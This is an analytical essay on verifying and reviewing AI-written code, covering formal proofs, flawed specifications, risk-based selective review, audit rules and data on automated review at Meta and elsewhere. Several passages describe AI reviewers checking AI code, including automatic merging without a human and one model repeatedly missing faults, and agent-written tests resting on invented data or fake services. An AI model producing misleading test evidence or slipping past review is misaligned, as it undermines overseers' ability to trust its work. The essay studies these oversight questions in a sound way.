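Formal verification used to require too much expert work for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines whose specification alone took years. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published a much larger project. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs and check for crashes. A proof can cover every input up to a set size, rather than only the sample a fuzz test tries.

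EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs finishes normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their length at about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes, so some of the proofs apply to the repaired code, not the version already in use.

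The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover problems with threads, libraries that load while the program runs, or hardware faults. The libraries may also contain bugs in functions that these test programs never call. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) points out that many deployed systems use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's company published a proof covering a complete x86 program.

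Proving that a program never crashes is valuable for libraries that read untrusted files, but it would not catch the bug in the refund loop, which pays twice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which software violates the implicit rules for how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them. Somebody has to make those rules explicit before a proof can rule out such bugs.

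Google DeepMind did this for the encryption in the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines, which is still more than 40 times the length of the refund change. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the proof covers a program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

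### Errors in specifications

A proof can be valid while its specification is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to formalise the deliberately false algebraic step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model declared x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A precondition that no real order meets would have the same effect on the refund function.

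A specification can also be true but incomplete. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes examines lean-zip, a compression program that ten agents built and verified. One of its main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, which would also be true of a program that copied its input unchanged.

Models often make such errors. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The proof software accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement together with faulty code. Only about a quarter of the resulting specifications were correct, whichever model wrote them. It therefore seems safer for a team to approve the specification before the agent writes any code.

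A model can also make mistakes when it translates code into a prover's language, and the proof then applies to the translation rather than the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to formalise how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original paper on the method. This specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. The Anthropic and Signal projects reduce this risk by working on compiled programs. Developers can also run the code and its translation on the same inputs and compare the results. OpenNET reports that Claude wrote a verified interpreter for part of Python, which agreed with the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million generated programs.

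A proof about a simplified model can be useful before any code exists. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how developers started formally verifying a blockchain's balance checks when they had only a design document, and later proved that the C++ function matched their model.

A reviewer can find a weak specification by trying examples on it. *VerusEval* (2026) automates this by testing whether a specification accepts correct results and rejects incorrect ones. For example, a shop could test its rule that refunds never exceed the payment on a case where a customer paid €80, requested a €30 refund and received €60. The rule accepts this result, so it is too weak.

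Reading a specification can take a lot of work too. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people spent most of their time on the definitions and statements, which needed dozens of rounds of review. For a complete cryptographic protocol, a person can have to check a thousand lines. The team found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand, especially with the English and formal versions side by side.

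### Retries, outside services and vague requirements

Suppose the shop wants to prove its first criterion for a single call to `send_refund`. The payment company's code isn't available, so the proof has to include an assumption about how the company behaves. The result depends on that assumption:

| Assumption | Original loop | Corrected loop |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout means the company paid nothing | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds |
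| The company may have paid, and it recognises repeated keys | Proof fails | Proof succeeds |
| The company may have paid, and it may forget keys between attempts | Proof fails | Proof fails |

The agent's own tests rely on the first assumption, and under it the faulty loop would pass formal verification. The prover cannot determine which assumption is correct, so a person has to compare them with the payment company's documentation and, after release, with its logs.

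A proof about one call also doesn't cover an employee retrying a failed refund. To cover retries, the specification would have to require at most one payment per returned item, however many times anyone calls the function. The proof would then fail until the shop saved and reused the key.

The Dafny function has a similar limit. If two employees each refund €50 on an €80 order at the same moment, both calls may start with `refunded` at zero. Each call satisfies the postcondition, but the customer receives €100.

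Some requirements cannot be stated formally. The shop can prove that every failed refund displays a message, but not that the message is clear. People also leave out requirements. Yuan and colleagues found that many of the general programming tasks their method still failed depended on steps the prompt did not mention. One prompt called for a log of deleted files, but the hidden test also required a particular Python logging function.

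## Choosing which code a person still reads

Tests, AI reviewers and proofs all miss faults that an informed reader might notice, but few teams have time to read everything their agents write. With selective review, a team decides in advance which changes people will read closely, which they will skim, and which they will merge based on other checks.

### Sorting changes by risk

How closely a change deserves reading depends mainly on how much harm a fault could do, how easily the team could undo it, whether the code handles input from strangers, and how likely the other checks are to catch a fault. The online shop might sort four of its changes like this:

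| Change | Possible harm | Undoing it | Input from strangers | Other checks | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on the help page | Slight confusion | Takes minutes | No | Preview of the page | Nothing, except in random samples |
| Faster weekly sales report | A bad stock order | Easy once someone notices | No | Comparison with the old report | The comparison |
| Photo uploads for returned items | An attacker gets into the server | Stolen data stays stolen | Yes | Security analyser | All code that handles the files |
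| Refunds with retries | Customers receive money twice | Code in minutes, money perhaps never | Little | Tests by the same agent | The payment calls, the retry loop and the fake payment company |

The worst answer, not the average, should determine how closely a person reads a change, because a change can look safe in most columns and still lose money. Another check should reduce that reading only if it covers the harm in question. The refund change passes all its tests, but the tests rest on the assumption that no money moves when a request times out.

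A reviewer can also read some parts of a change more closely than others. Suppose 90 of the 600 lines in the refund change call the payment company or imitate it in tests. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague could read those 90 lines in about 14 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for the whole diff.

The simplest automated method sorts changes by file location. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve. If several rules cover a change, the strictest applies. The software reads the policy from the main branch, so a pull request cannot loosen the rules that apply to it. Location is a crude guide to risk, though, because a change to a shared rounding function could alter every refund without touching a payment file.

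The team that builds Claude Code also sorts changes by their content. A classifier determines whether a change needs approval from nobody, one person or two, and changes to some files always need a person's approval (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026). At Meta, a statistical model predicts how likely each change is to cause a production incident, according to *RADAR at Meta* (2026). If a bot's change ranks low enough in risk, a language model reviews it and it goes through deterministic checks. If it passes, it can merge without a human reviewer.

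Meta's model expresses risk as a percentile, which ranks a change against others but does not give the probability of an incident. A model of this kind also learns from past incidents, so it may underrate a type of harm the company has never experienced. For example, the shop had no refunds before this change, so its past incidents include no duplicate refunds for a model to learn from.

The strength of the other checks is the hardest of the four to judge, because several checks can share a weakness. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) points out that every automated reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29. These are one developer's records, so the rate may not hold elsewhere, but a team that counts several reviews by one model as separate checks is probably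 reading too little of its code.

### How reviewers say they choose

Many reviewers already sort AI-written changes informally. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 239 practitioners recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn, probably the same survey as in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Almost half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

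Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed CI. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
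| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The type of change mattered more than who wrote it. Willingness to accept AI-written changes differed by 68 percentage points between cleanup and security-sensitive code. The largest difference between human and AI authors was 33 points, for reorganised code, where the author claims that the code's behaviour has not changed and passing tests can only partly confirm it. The effect of AI authorship may be smaller than the table suggests, because the question about AI always came second and its wording put more emphasis on human explanation.

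The respondents' ranking mostly fits the four criteria, but their relaxed attitude to new tests is risky. In the refund change, the clearest sign of trouble is the fake payment company in the agent's tests. One respondent no longer just skims AI-written tests, after seeing many that used invented data or missed edge cases.

Most respondents also set conditions for starting a detailed review. Two thirds (66.5%) wanted passing tests first, and 56.9% wanted a clear description. They most often postponed or skipped pull requests with vague AI-generated descriptions (64.9%), very large undivided ones (51.0%), and those that changed behaviour without tests (51.0%). Only 19.2% applied the same conditions regardless of the author.

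Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, wanted to automate such conditions, so that a pull request would have to pass a machine check before a person was asked to review it. This would save reviewers time but would not necessarily direct them to the most dangerous code. The refund change meets the two most common conditions because it has passing tests and a clear description. Its size might delay it, but a smaller version could contain the same faulty loop.

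Some respondents wanted rules that address risk more directly. Of the 171 usable suggestions for new team rules, a third were to require evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback plan for a database update, and 15.2% were to send risky changes to a specialist. The shop could require the lost-reply test for payment code.

Rahman and colleagues recorded what people say they do, and did not test whether any of these conditions catch faults.

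### How many faults selective reading catches

Suppose the shop merges 1,000 changes in three months, and 50 of them contain a fault that every automatic check missed. Its developers have time to read 200 changes carefully, and they notice the fault in 60% of the faulty changes they read. That rate is optimistic, since it is about what Jones reported for formal inspections.

Suppose reviewers can read 200 of 1,000 changes and detect 60% of the faulty changes they read. The share of all faulty changes they catch is the share of faulty changes they read multiplied by this detection rate. If they pick the 200 at random, they can expect to read 20% of the faulty changes and catch 12% (0.2 × 0.6). If they use a risk ranking that puts 70% of the faulty changes in the top 200, they can expect to catch 42% (0.7 × 0.6).

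| What people read | Faulty changes they read | Faulty changes they catch | Share of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 changes at random | 10 | 6 | 12% |
| The 200 highest-ranked changes | 35 | 21 | 42% |
| All 1,000, equally carefully | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All 1,000, in the time for 200 | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The last row assumes that detection falls to 30% when people read five times as fast. Reading everything in the same total time would beat the ranking only if hurried readers still caught more than 42% of the faulty changes.

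The advantage depends on the assumption that the ranking captures 70% of the faulty changes. A ranking that captured only 20% would be no better than chance. The shop cannot tell which it has by reading only the top 200, because the faulty changes the ranking missed are among the other 800. It should therefore spend some of its reading time on random changes from those 800, even though each is less likely to contain a fault.

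Counting faults gives a misspelled label the same weight as a double refund. A ranking meant to prevent damage should multiply the chance of a fault by its cost. A change with a 2% chance of losing €50,000 has an expected loss of €1,000, so a reviewer should read it before one with a 20% chance of losing €500, which has an expected loss of €100.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reader who never misses a fault checks 300 random changes from the group that nobody normally reads, and finds no faults. The true share of faulty changes could still be about 1%, which is the 95% upper bound. If the share were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no faults in 300 changes would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and a higher share would make that result even less likely. Dividing three by the number of changes checked gives almost the same bound.

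For the shop's 800 lower-risk changes, a bound of 1% would still allow eight faulty ones every three months.

Readers miss some faults, which weakens the bound. If 1% of changes are faulty and a reader recognises 60% of those, the reader will report a fault in only 0.6% of changes, so a sample with no reported faults is more likely to occur by chance. The upper bound on the fault rate p comes from solving (1 − 0.6p)^300 = 0.05, which gives about 1.7%.

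| Share of faulty changes the reader recognises | Upper bound after 300 clean readings | Clean readings needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 500 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 1,000 |

The detection rate also varies between kinds of fault. A reader who does not know how the payment company treats idempotency keys may have almost no chance of noticing the fault in the refund loop. For faults like that, 300 readings that find nothing are almost no evidence that the code is free of them, and 3,000 by the same person would not be much better.

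A team can estimate its detection rate by planting known faults in changes before review and removing them before merging. The estimate will be rough. If readers find 12 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could be between 36% and 81%, which puts the bound after 300 clean readings between 1.2% and 2.8%. Planted faults may also be easier to notice than natural ones.

If the shop reads 40 random low-risk changes a month, it needs seven and a half months to collect a sample of 300. By then it will probably have switched to a newer coding agent, so the oldest changes in the sample will come from an agent it no longer uses.

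### Naming an owner

Osmani (2026) argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* that every change needs a person who owns the decision to ship it, however little of the code they read. The Claude Code team puts this as "You land it, you own it". After a release, the change's author and the engineer on call watch it and can switch the feature off or restore the previous version. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

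Before reviewing an AI-written pull request, 41.8% of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues also want evidence that a known person will maintain the code, and 32.2% look for an explicit statement of ownership. Such a statement is weak evidence because an agent can write it. When judging newcomers, 82.4% of respondents found a professional response to review feedback highly or extremely influential, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile.

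A contributor can paste the reviewer's question into the prompt, so even a good written answer may come from the agent. It is better to ask in conversation. The owner of the refund change, for example, should be able to say what happens if the payment company pays but its reply gets lost. The question takes less than a minute to ask, and an owner who can't answer it learns which code to read first.

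Ownership means little if one person owns more changes than they can think about. Osmani reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully. One rule that survey respondents proposed would limit how many AI-written pull requests each contributor can have open at once. This would slow the team down but give each owner time to answer for their changes.

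### What audit standards require

Companies that handle card payments have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Its code review rules apply to custom software on systems that hold card data or connect to ones that do. The shop uses an outside payment company, so whether those rules cover its refund code depends on how the shop has connected that code to the payment company.

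The standard requires a review for security vulnerabilities before release, but the review can be manual, automated or both. If it is manual, the reviewer must be someone other than the author who knows about code review and secure coding, and management must approve the change before release. Anyone with formal responsibility for releases counts as management if they are neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review involves at least three people.

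A company with automated review still needs people, because PCI DSS separately requires that someone authorise every change to live systems. It also requires companies to separate the roles of developing software and running it, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. This separation is partly meant to prevent fraud, since two people would have to collude to hide a harmful change. Small companies can instead use other controls that provide accountability.

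The rule on manual review does not mention coding agents. The cautious interpretation treats the developer who prompted the agent as the author, so someone else has to review the code. The Claude Code team's goal of one person per change, who can be the author, would not satisfy the rule on its own.

A review can meet this standard and still miss the refund fault, because the standard is mainly about protecting card data and the faulty loop exposes none. The accompanying guidance does recommend checking a program's behavior for logical vulnerabilities.

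SOC 2 leaves more detail to each company. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criterion on software changes is that the company authorises, tests and approves them, but it does not require a person to read every diff. The company describes its own procedure, and the accountant checks whether the company follows it. If the shop's policy requires human approval for every pull request, the shop should change the policy before it lets an agent approve any.

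Auditors often check a sample of changes. In its slides, the PCI Security Standards Council tells assessors to choose the sample without undue influence from the company, and to examine every item if software can do it quickly. A program can easily confirm that all 1,000 of the shop's changes have an approval on record, but the record does not show whether the approver read the code.

### Whether somebody has to understand the code

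Rules about approval don't specify how much the approver should know about the code. In *AI-assisted programming for spmd_types*, ezyang describes one of the strictest approaches. ezyang works on PyTorch, a machine learning library, and built a tool that checks PyTorch programs for errors. AI wrote all of the code, and ezyang read every line, which took undivided attention and was the slowest part of the work. When something in the code was surprising, ezyang asked the model about it or requested a change.

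The method depends on the developer's knowledge. ezyang could have written the code without AI and could keep the whole design in mind, which made unexpected choices easy to notice.

ezyang's main purpose is to keep a person's understanding of the program up to date, and catching bugs is secondary. ezyang accepts that some of the code will remain only partly understood, as happens with handwritten code, and that developers can fix a bug in a single function later. The overall design is harder to change, but ezyang thinks people can mostly judge it without reading every line. These concessions weaken the case for reading everything. Fixing bugs later also suits a programming tool better than a payment service, which cannot easily recover money it has already sent.

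Reading code can help a team agree on how its software should work. ezyang's *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* gives the example of a pull request full of unnecessary error handling. The reviewer could ask a model to remove it, but the colleague who submitted it would probably accept similar code next time. A comment that persuades the colleague improves later changes too. Teams that read fewer changes lose some of these conversations and need other ways to have them.

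Osmani, who helps build Claude Code and admits to not being neutral, wants some review of every change but no longer recommends reading every line. How soon a team can stop depends on how hard it is to check code nobody has read, and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. This explains why a change to a help page needs less reading than a change to how refunds are issued. At Anthropic, though, Osmani says the person who approves a change currently decides how closely to read it. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approve more and comment less as they gain experience with agents, so a team would be safer setting a minimum depth of review for each type of change in advance.

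Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published stages in which people gradually move from reading code to improving what the agent knows. When something goes wrong in the later stages, the team asks what information the model lacked and adds it for next time. Cherny places Anthropic at the third stage and Cherny's own work at the fourth, and warns teams to build reliable automatic checks before they advance. No one could read all the code from Cherny's agents, which number a few hundred on some days and thousands or tens of thousands on others, according to Fortune (2026).

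Improving a rule in the context can prevent the same mistake in many later changes, while correcting a single diff fixes it once. If the shop discovers the double refunds, it can rewrite its house rule and add a check for keys created inside a loop. But it may not learn of them from complaints, because a customer who receives no refund will complain, while one who receives €60 instead of €30 may say nothing. A team that improves its agents in response to complaints would fix the missing refunds and could leave the double ones in place for months.

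This problem is worse in research, where there are no customers to complain about a wrong result. Suppose a team asks an agent to compare ten ways of training a safer model, and the program that scores them has a bug that favours one method. The tests pass because they only check that the program produces scores. Researchers are likely to investigate a disappointing result, but may accept a welcome one without looking for errors. Further experiments would then build on the wrong method. A company might even release a dangerous model, and people might discover the mistake only after the model had done harm. So there is a good case for people to understand the code behind such results, even if they let agents iterate freely on a website.

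Human readers miss faults too, as the colleague who skimmed the refund change did. Osmani cites an analysis in which automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai, and notes that most of those bugs had got past careful people. This is good evidence for adding automated review but weaker evidence against human reading, because the analysis covered only bugs that had reached users and so left out every bug that a reviewer had stopped.

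Human review is valuable mainly for finding faults that the other checks miss. Tests, reviewing models and improved context can all share the same wrong assumption, such as that a payment that timed out did not go through. A person who knows how payments work may question that assumption, though this is far from certain. Someone who reads every line without understanding the code's purpose is much less likely to question it.

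Selective review doesn't require anyone to understand the whole program. The Claude Code team says that no one keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That was probably true of many large programs before coding agents, although each part usually had an author who had once understood it. A team with little time could concentrate on the code that produces its evidence, including tests, stand-ins for outside services, scoring programs, and the code that separates training data from test data. This code is often much shorter than the program it checks, and a fault in it can make many later results look better than they are. Researchers can also recalculate a few scores by hand, which may reveal a bug in the scoring program that everyone who read it missed.

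## Measured results in teams that rely on automated review

Teams often adopt coding agents, AI reviewers and selective reading around the same time. Their records can show whether reviews became faster or failures more common, but seldom which method caused the change.

### One million pull requests in three eras

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source GitHub projects and divided each project's history into three eras. The first ended when a language model first took part in a review. In the second, AI reviewers did little more than comment on changes. The third began with the first review by an agent, which could also look up other files and run tools. People still did many reviews without an agent in the third era.

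The researchers measured efficiency as the number of days between the opening of a pull request and the final decision, divided by the number of changed lines in thousands. A 600-line change that waits three days scores 5 days per 1,000 lines, while a 60-line change with the same wait scores 50. A project can therefore seem to become more efficient because its changes get bigger. Careless approval also improves the score. If the shop's reviewer skimmed the refund change, missed the double refund and approved it within an hour, the review would score about 0.07, which counts as excellent on this measure.

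For quality, the researchers counted six "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process:

| Review smell | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sleeping review | The decision takes more than two days |
| Review buddies | The same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests |
| Large changeset | More than 500 lines changed |
| Ping-pong | More than three rounds of requested changes |
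| Missing context | The description is empty or links to no background |
| Lack of review | Nobody but the author takes part |

None of these rules counts faults in the code. Over 80% of pull requests already had at least one smell before AI reviewers came into use, so a smell is only weak evidence of a bad review.

The projects fell into three groups according to how AI reviewers spread through them. The table adds the reported changes to each group's starting values. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the first era.

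| | Gradual adoption | Rapid LLM adoption | Rapid agent adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of projects | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Reviews with an LLM, second era | 8% | 91% | 19% |
| Reviews with an agent, third era | 36% | 93% | 76% |
| Days per 1,000 lines, first era | 8.5 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| Second era | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Third era | 6.0* | 5.3 | 5.9* |
| Pull requests with a smell, first era | 83.8% | 83.6% | 81.0% |
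| Second era | 87.6% | 91.6%* | 85.4% |
| Third era | 85.8% | 88.0%* | 83.5% |

The two groups that became faster had started slower than the third, and all three ended at 5.3 to 6.0 days. Slow projects may have had more to gain from AI reviewers, but unusually slow projects tend to move back towards the average anyway. Comparing them with similar projects that never adopted AI reviewers could separate these explanations, but the study included none.

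The gradual group also suggests other causes, since agents took part in only 36% of its reviews in the third era. If the figures are averages and the remaining reviews took as long as before, the average time for reviews with an agent would have had to fall from 8.5 days to about 1.6. It seems more likely that something else also made these projects faster. Larger code changes are probably not the main reason, since the share of pull requests over 500 lines stayed flat across the eras.

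The rise in smells came mainly from review buddies, which went from 45.9% to 69.1% of pull requests in the rapid LLM group. A tool that comments on every pull request meets this definition, so projects switching on such a tool may account for much of the increase. Relying on one reviewer can still be a problem if it keeps missing the same faults, as Claude did in Song's experiment.

### Which combinations of people and AI did best

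Zhong and colleagues also grouped reviews by the order in which people and AI commented. In the third era, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were the fastest. They were faster than human-only reviews in the gradual and rapid agent groups, but human-only reviews were just as fast in the rapid LLM group.

In the second era, reviews in which a person commented first and a language model joined later were slower than human-only reviews in all three groups. People wrote a median of four comments in these reviews, compared with two in human-only reviews.

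Human-only reviews had the fewest smells. In the second and third eras, 69% to 76% of them had at least one, compared with 78% to 94% of reviews with an AI. Review buddies again caused most of the difference, so no combination was clearly best at both speed and quality.

In 75% to 95% of the fast reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one brief comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the fix. This may be a sensible division of labour, or the person may have trusted the summary too much. The study did not check whether the merged code worked, so it cannot distinguish the two.

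After adjusting for the size and type of the change, the experience of the people involved, and the amount of discussion, the researchers found that the predicted probability of a slower-than-median review with several agents was 50% lower than for human-only reviews in the gradual group and 13% lower in the rapid agent group, but 37% higher in the rapid LLM group. In the first two groups, reviews with several agents were also less likely to take more than two days. The two-day measure is not divided by the number of lines, so the greater speed is not just a result of agents reviewing bigger changes.

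Zhong and colleagues call these results "explanatory, not causal". Maintainers may bring in agents for changes that would have gone through quickly anyway. Adjusting for discussion and later commits can also hide part of an AI reviewer's effect, because its comments can lead to both.

### Automatic approval at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines per human-merged change rose by 105.9% in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. Agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell by an unstated amount, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

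Meta's response was RADAR, the system that sorts changes by predicted risk and approves some of them without a person. The conditions depend on where the change came from:

| Source | Main conditions for skipping human review |
|---|---|
| A deterministic program that rewrites code | People approve the program once, and its changes then need no individual review |
| A language model that rewrites code in bulk | Each change passes a risk threshold and a review by another model |
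| An agent with a prepared prompt, such as one for removing unused code | The same checks, plus 60 days without an incident and with few reverts or rejections |
| A developer | By default, the change is in the 5% with the lowest predicted risk, and it passes a model's review and a stricter final check |

The reviewing model's confidence score must be at least 8 out of 10, and the model must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or added logging. The shop's refund change would probably still go to a person, because it adds behaviour that moves money.

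Meta's RADAR reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. Meta designed RADAR to select changes that rarely cause trouble, so these results do not show that automatic review is safer than human review.

Selection alone can produce a large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% contain the other 40% of incident-causing changes, so their incident rate is about 7% of the rate among flagged changes ((0.4 / 0.9) ÷ (0.6 / 0.1)), even if both groups get the same review. RADAR is usually more selective than this.

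A footnote in the paper may be more informative than the ratio. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote's wording is unclear. Hindsight usually makes faults seem easier to spot than they were, which makes this judgement more credible. However, it came from within the company that built the system.

Meta also relaxed RADAR's risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which the approval rate reached 60.3%. Adams and colleagues say the looser threshold did not reduce safety, but they give revert and incident rates only for the whole period, so either rate could have risen after the change without readers being able to tell. They acknowledge that other rules and the models may have changed at the same time.

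The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a reduction cannot exceed 100%. DX, a company that measures developer productivity, interprets this as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower for RADAR-reviewed changes than for human-reviewed ones. Simple changes usually take less time to review anyway, so RADAR may not have caused all of the reduction.

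### Incidents, failed releases and later fixes

DORA, a Google research programme, measures instability after code is merged in two ways. The change failure rate is the share of deployments (releases to the live system) that fail, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned and made in response to a production problem (RedMonk, 2025).

DORA's latest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), restates the results of its 2025 survey. Greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery and better code quality, but also with more instability. The rise in instability was the second-largest effect DORA estimated, after the gain in individual effectiveness. The survey had about 5,000 respondents, according to TechTarget. Its effects are expressed in standard deviations, which do not show how many extra failures a team should expect.

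Even a small rise in the failure rate matters when releases also become more frequent. In a hypothetical example from the 2026 report, a company's deployments rise 12%, from 50 to 56 a year, and its change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Its failures would then rise 34%, from 2.5 to 3.4 a year.

DORA expects the instability to be temporary, as teams learn to use AI and improve their testing. A 2026 survey could have tested this, but DORA is not running one, according to Circei's *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026). The 2025 results also provide little evidence about teams that leave most of the coding to agents. In Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026), Riggins, a technology journalist, notes that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent.

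More recent figures come from companies that sell ways to measure software teams. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* compares the changes it found in its own customer data in two successive years:

| Faros data | 2025 finding | 2026 finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Pull request size | +154% | +51.3% |
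| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | Not measured | +242.7% |

Faros says the 2026 findings are based on two years of data from 22,000 developers. If the increases in merged pull requests and in incidents per pull request can be multiplied, incidents per developer roughly quadrupled, while bugs per developer rose by only 54%. This difference could arise, for example, because teams now miss more of the serious bugs before release, or because of differences in how companies record bugs and incidents. The figures describe Faros's customers and do not show that AI caused the increases.

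Review time may have risen in the Faros data but fallen on GitHub because Zhong and colleagues divided review time by the size of the change and studied open-source projects, while Faros measured companies. Another possible explanation is that automatic review is fast while changes that need a person increasingly have to wait, as happened at Meta.

Faros also reports an 861% increase in code churn, which usually means code that developers rewrite or delete soon after writing it. This could mean that AI-written code does not last. But the increase is hard to interpret without the starting level, because a rise from 1% to 9.6% of lines would be much less serious than one from 5% to 48%. Agents also make rewriting easy, so a team may replace working code that it would once have left alone.

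DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* found that code became easier to maintain while confidence in changing it fell. Many organisations' change failure rates now vary by up to three percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. Chance could explain much of this in smaller organisations. With 200 deployments a quarter and a constant failure rate of 4%, chance would regularly move the measured rate by up to 2.7 points. Such a company could easily credit a new AI reviewer for a drop in failures that happened by chance.

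### How much human work remains

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how much of the code people reviewed, because a developer could steer an agent closely without reading its code, or read every line and find nothing to correct.

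At Meta, an agent that handles well-defined tasks, such as removing unused code, merges about 3,000 changes a week. Of these, 41% need human revision, even though the tasks are much narrower than adding refunds to a payment service.

Correcting AI output also takes time. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a 2026 survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams. The share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders said they spend more time than developers do managing and correcting AI output. The fall may partly reflect a change in perception, because people who have used agents for a year may have forgotten how long the work used to take.

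### What a randomised comparison would need

None of these results comes from a randomised comparison of selective and full review. Companies choose which code changes to automate, and they often alter several practices at once. For example, when Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, the company also changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If its incident rate fell afterwards, it would be hard to tell which of these practices was responsible.

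Meta could test the effect of human review on the changes that RADAR is ready to approve. It could merge a random half of them automatically, send the other half to a person, and count the incidents and reverts in each group. The two groups would be about equally risky, so a clear difference in the counts would be due to the human review.

Incidents are rare, so such an experiment needs many changes. If 0.2% of automatically approved changes cause an incident and human review would halve that rate, each group needs about 23,500 changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect enough within weeks. The shop, which merges 1,000 changes every three months, would need almost 12 years.

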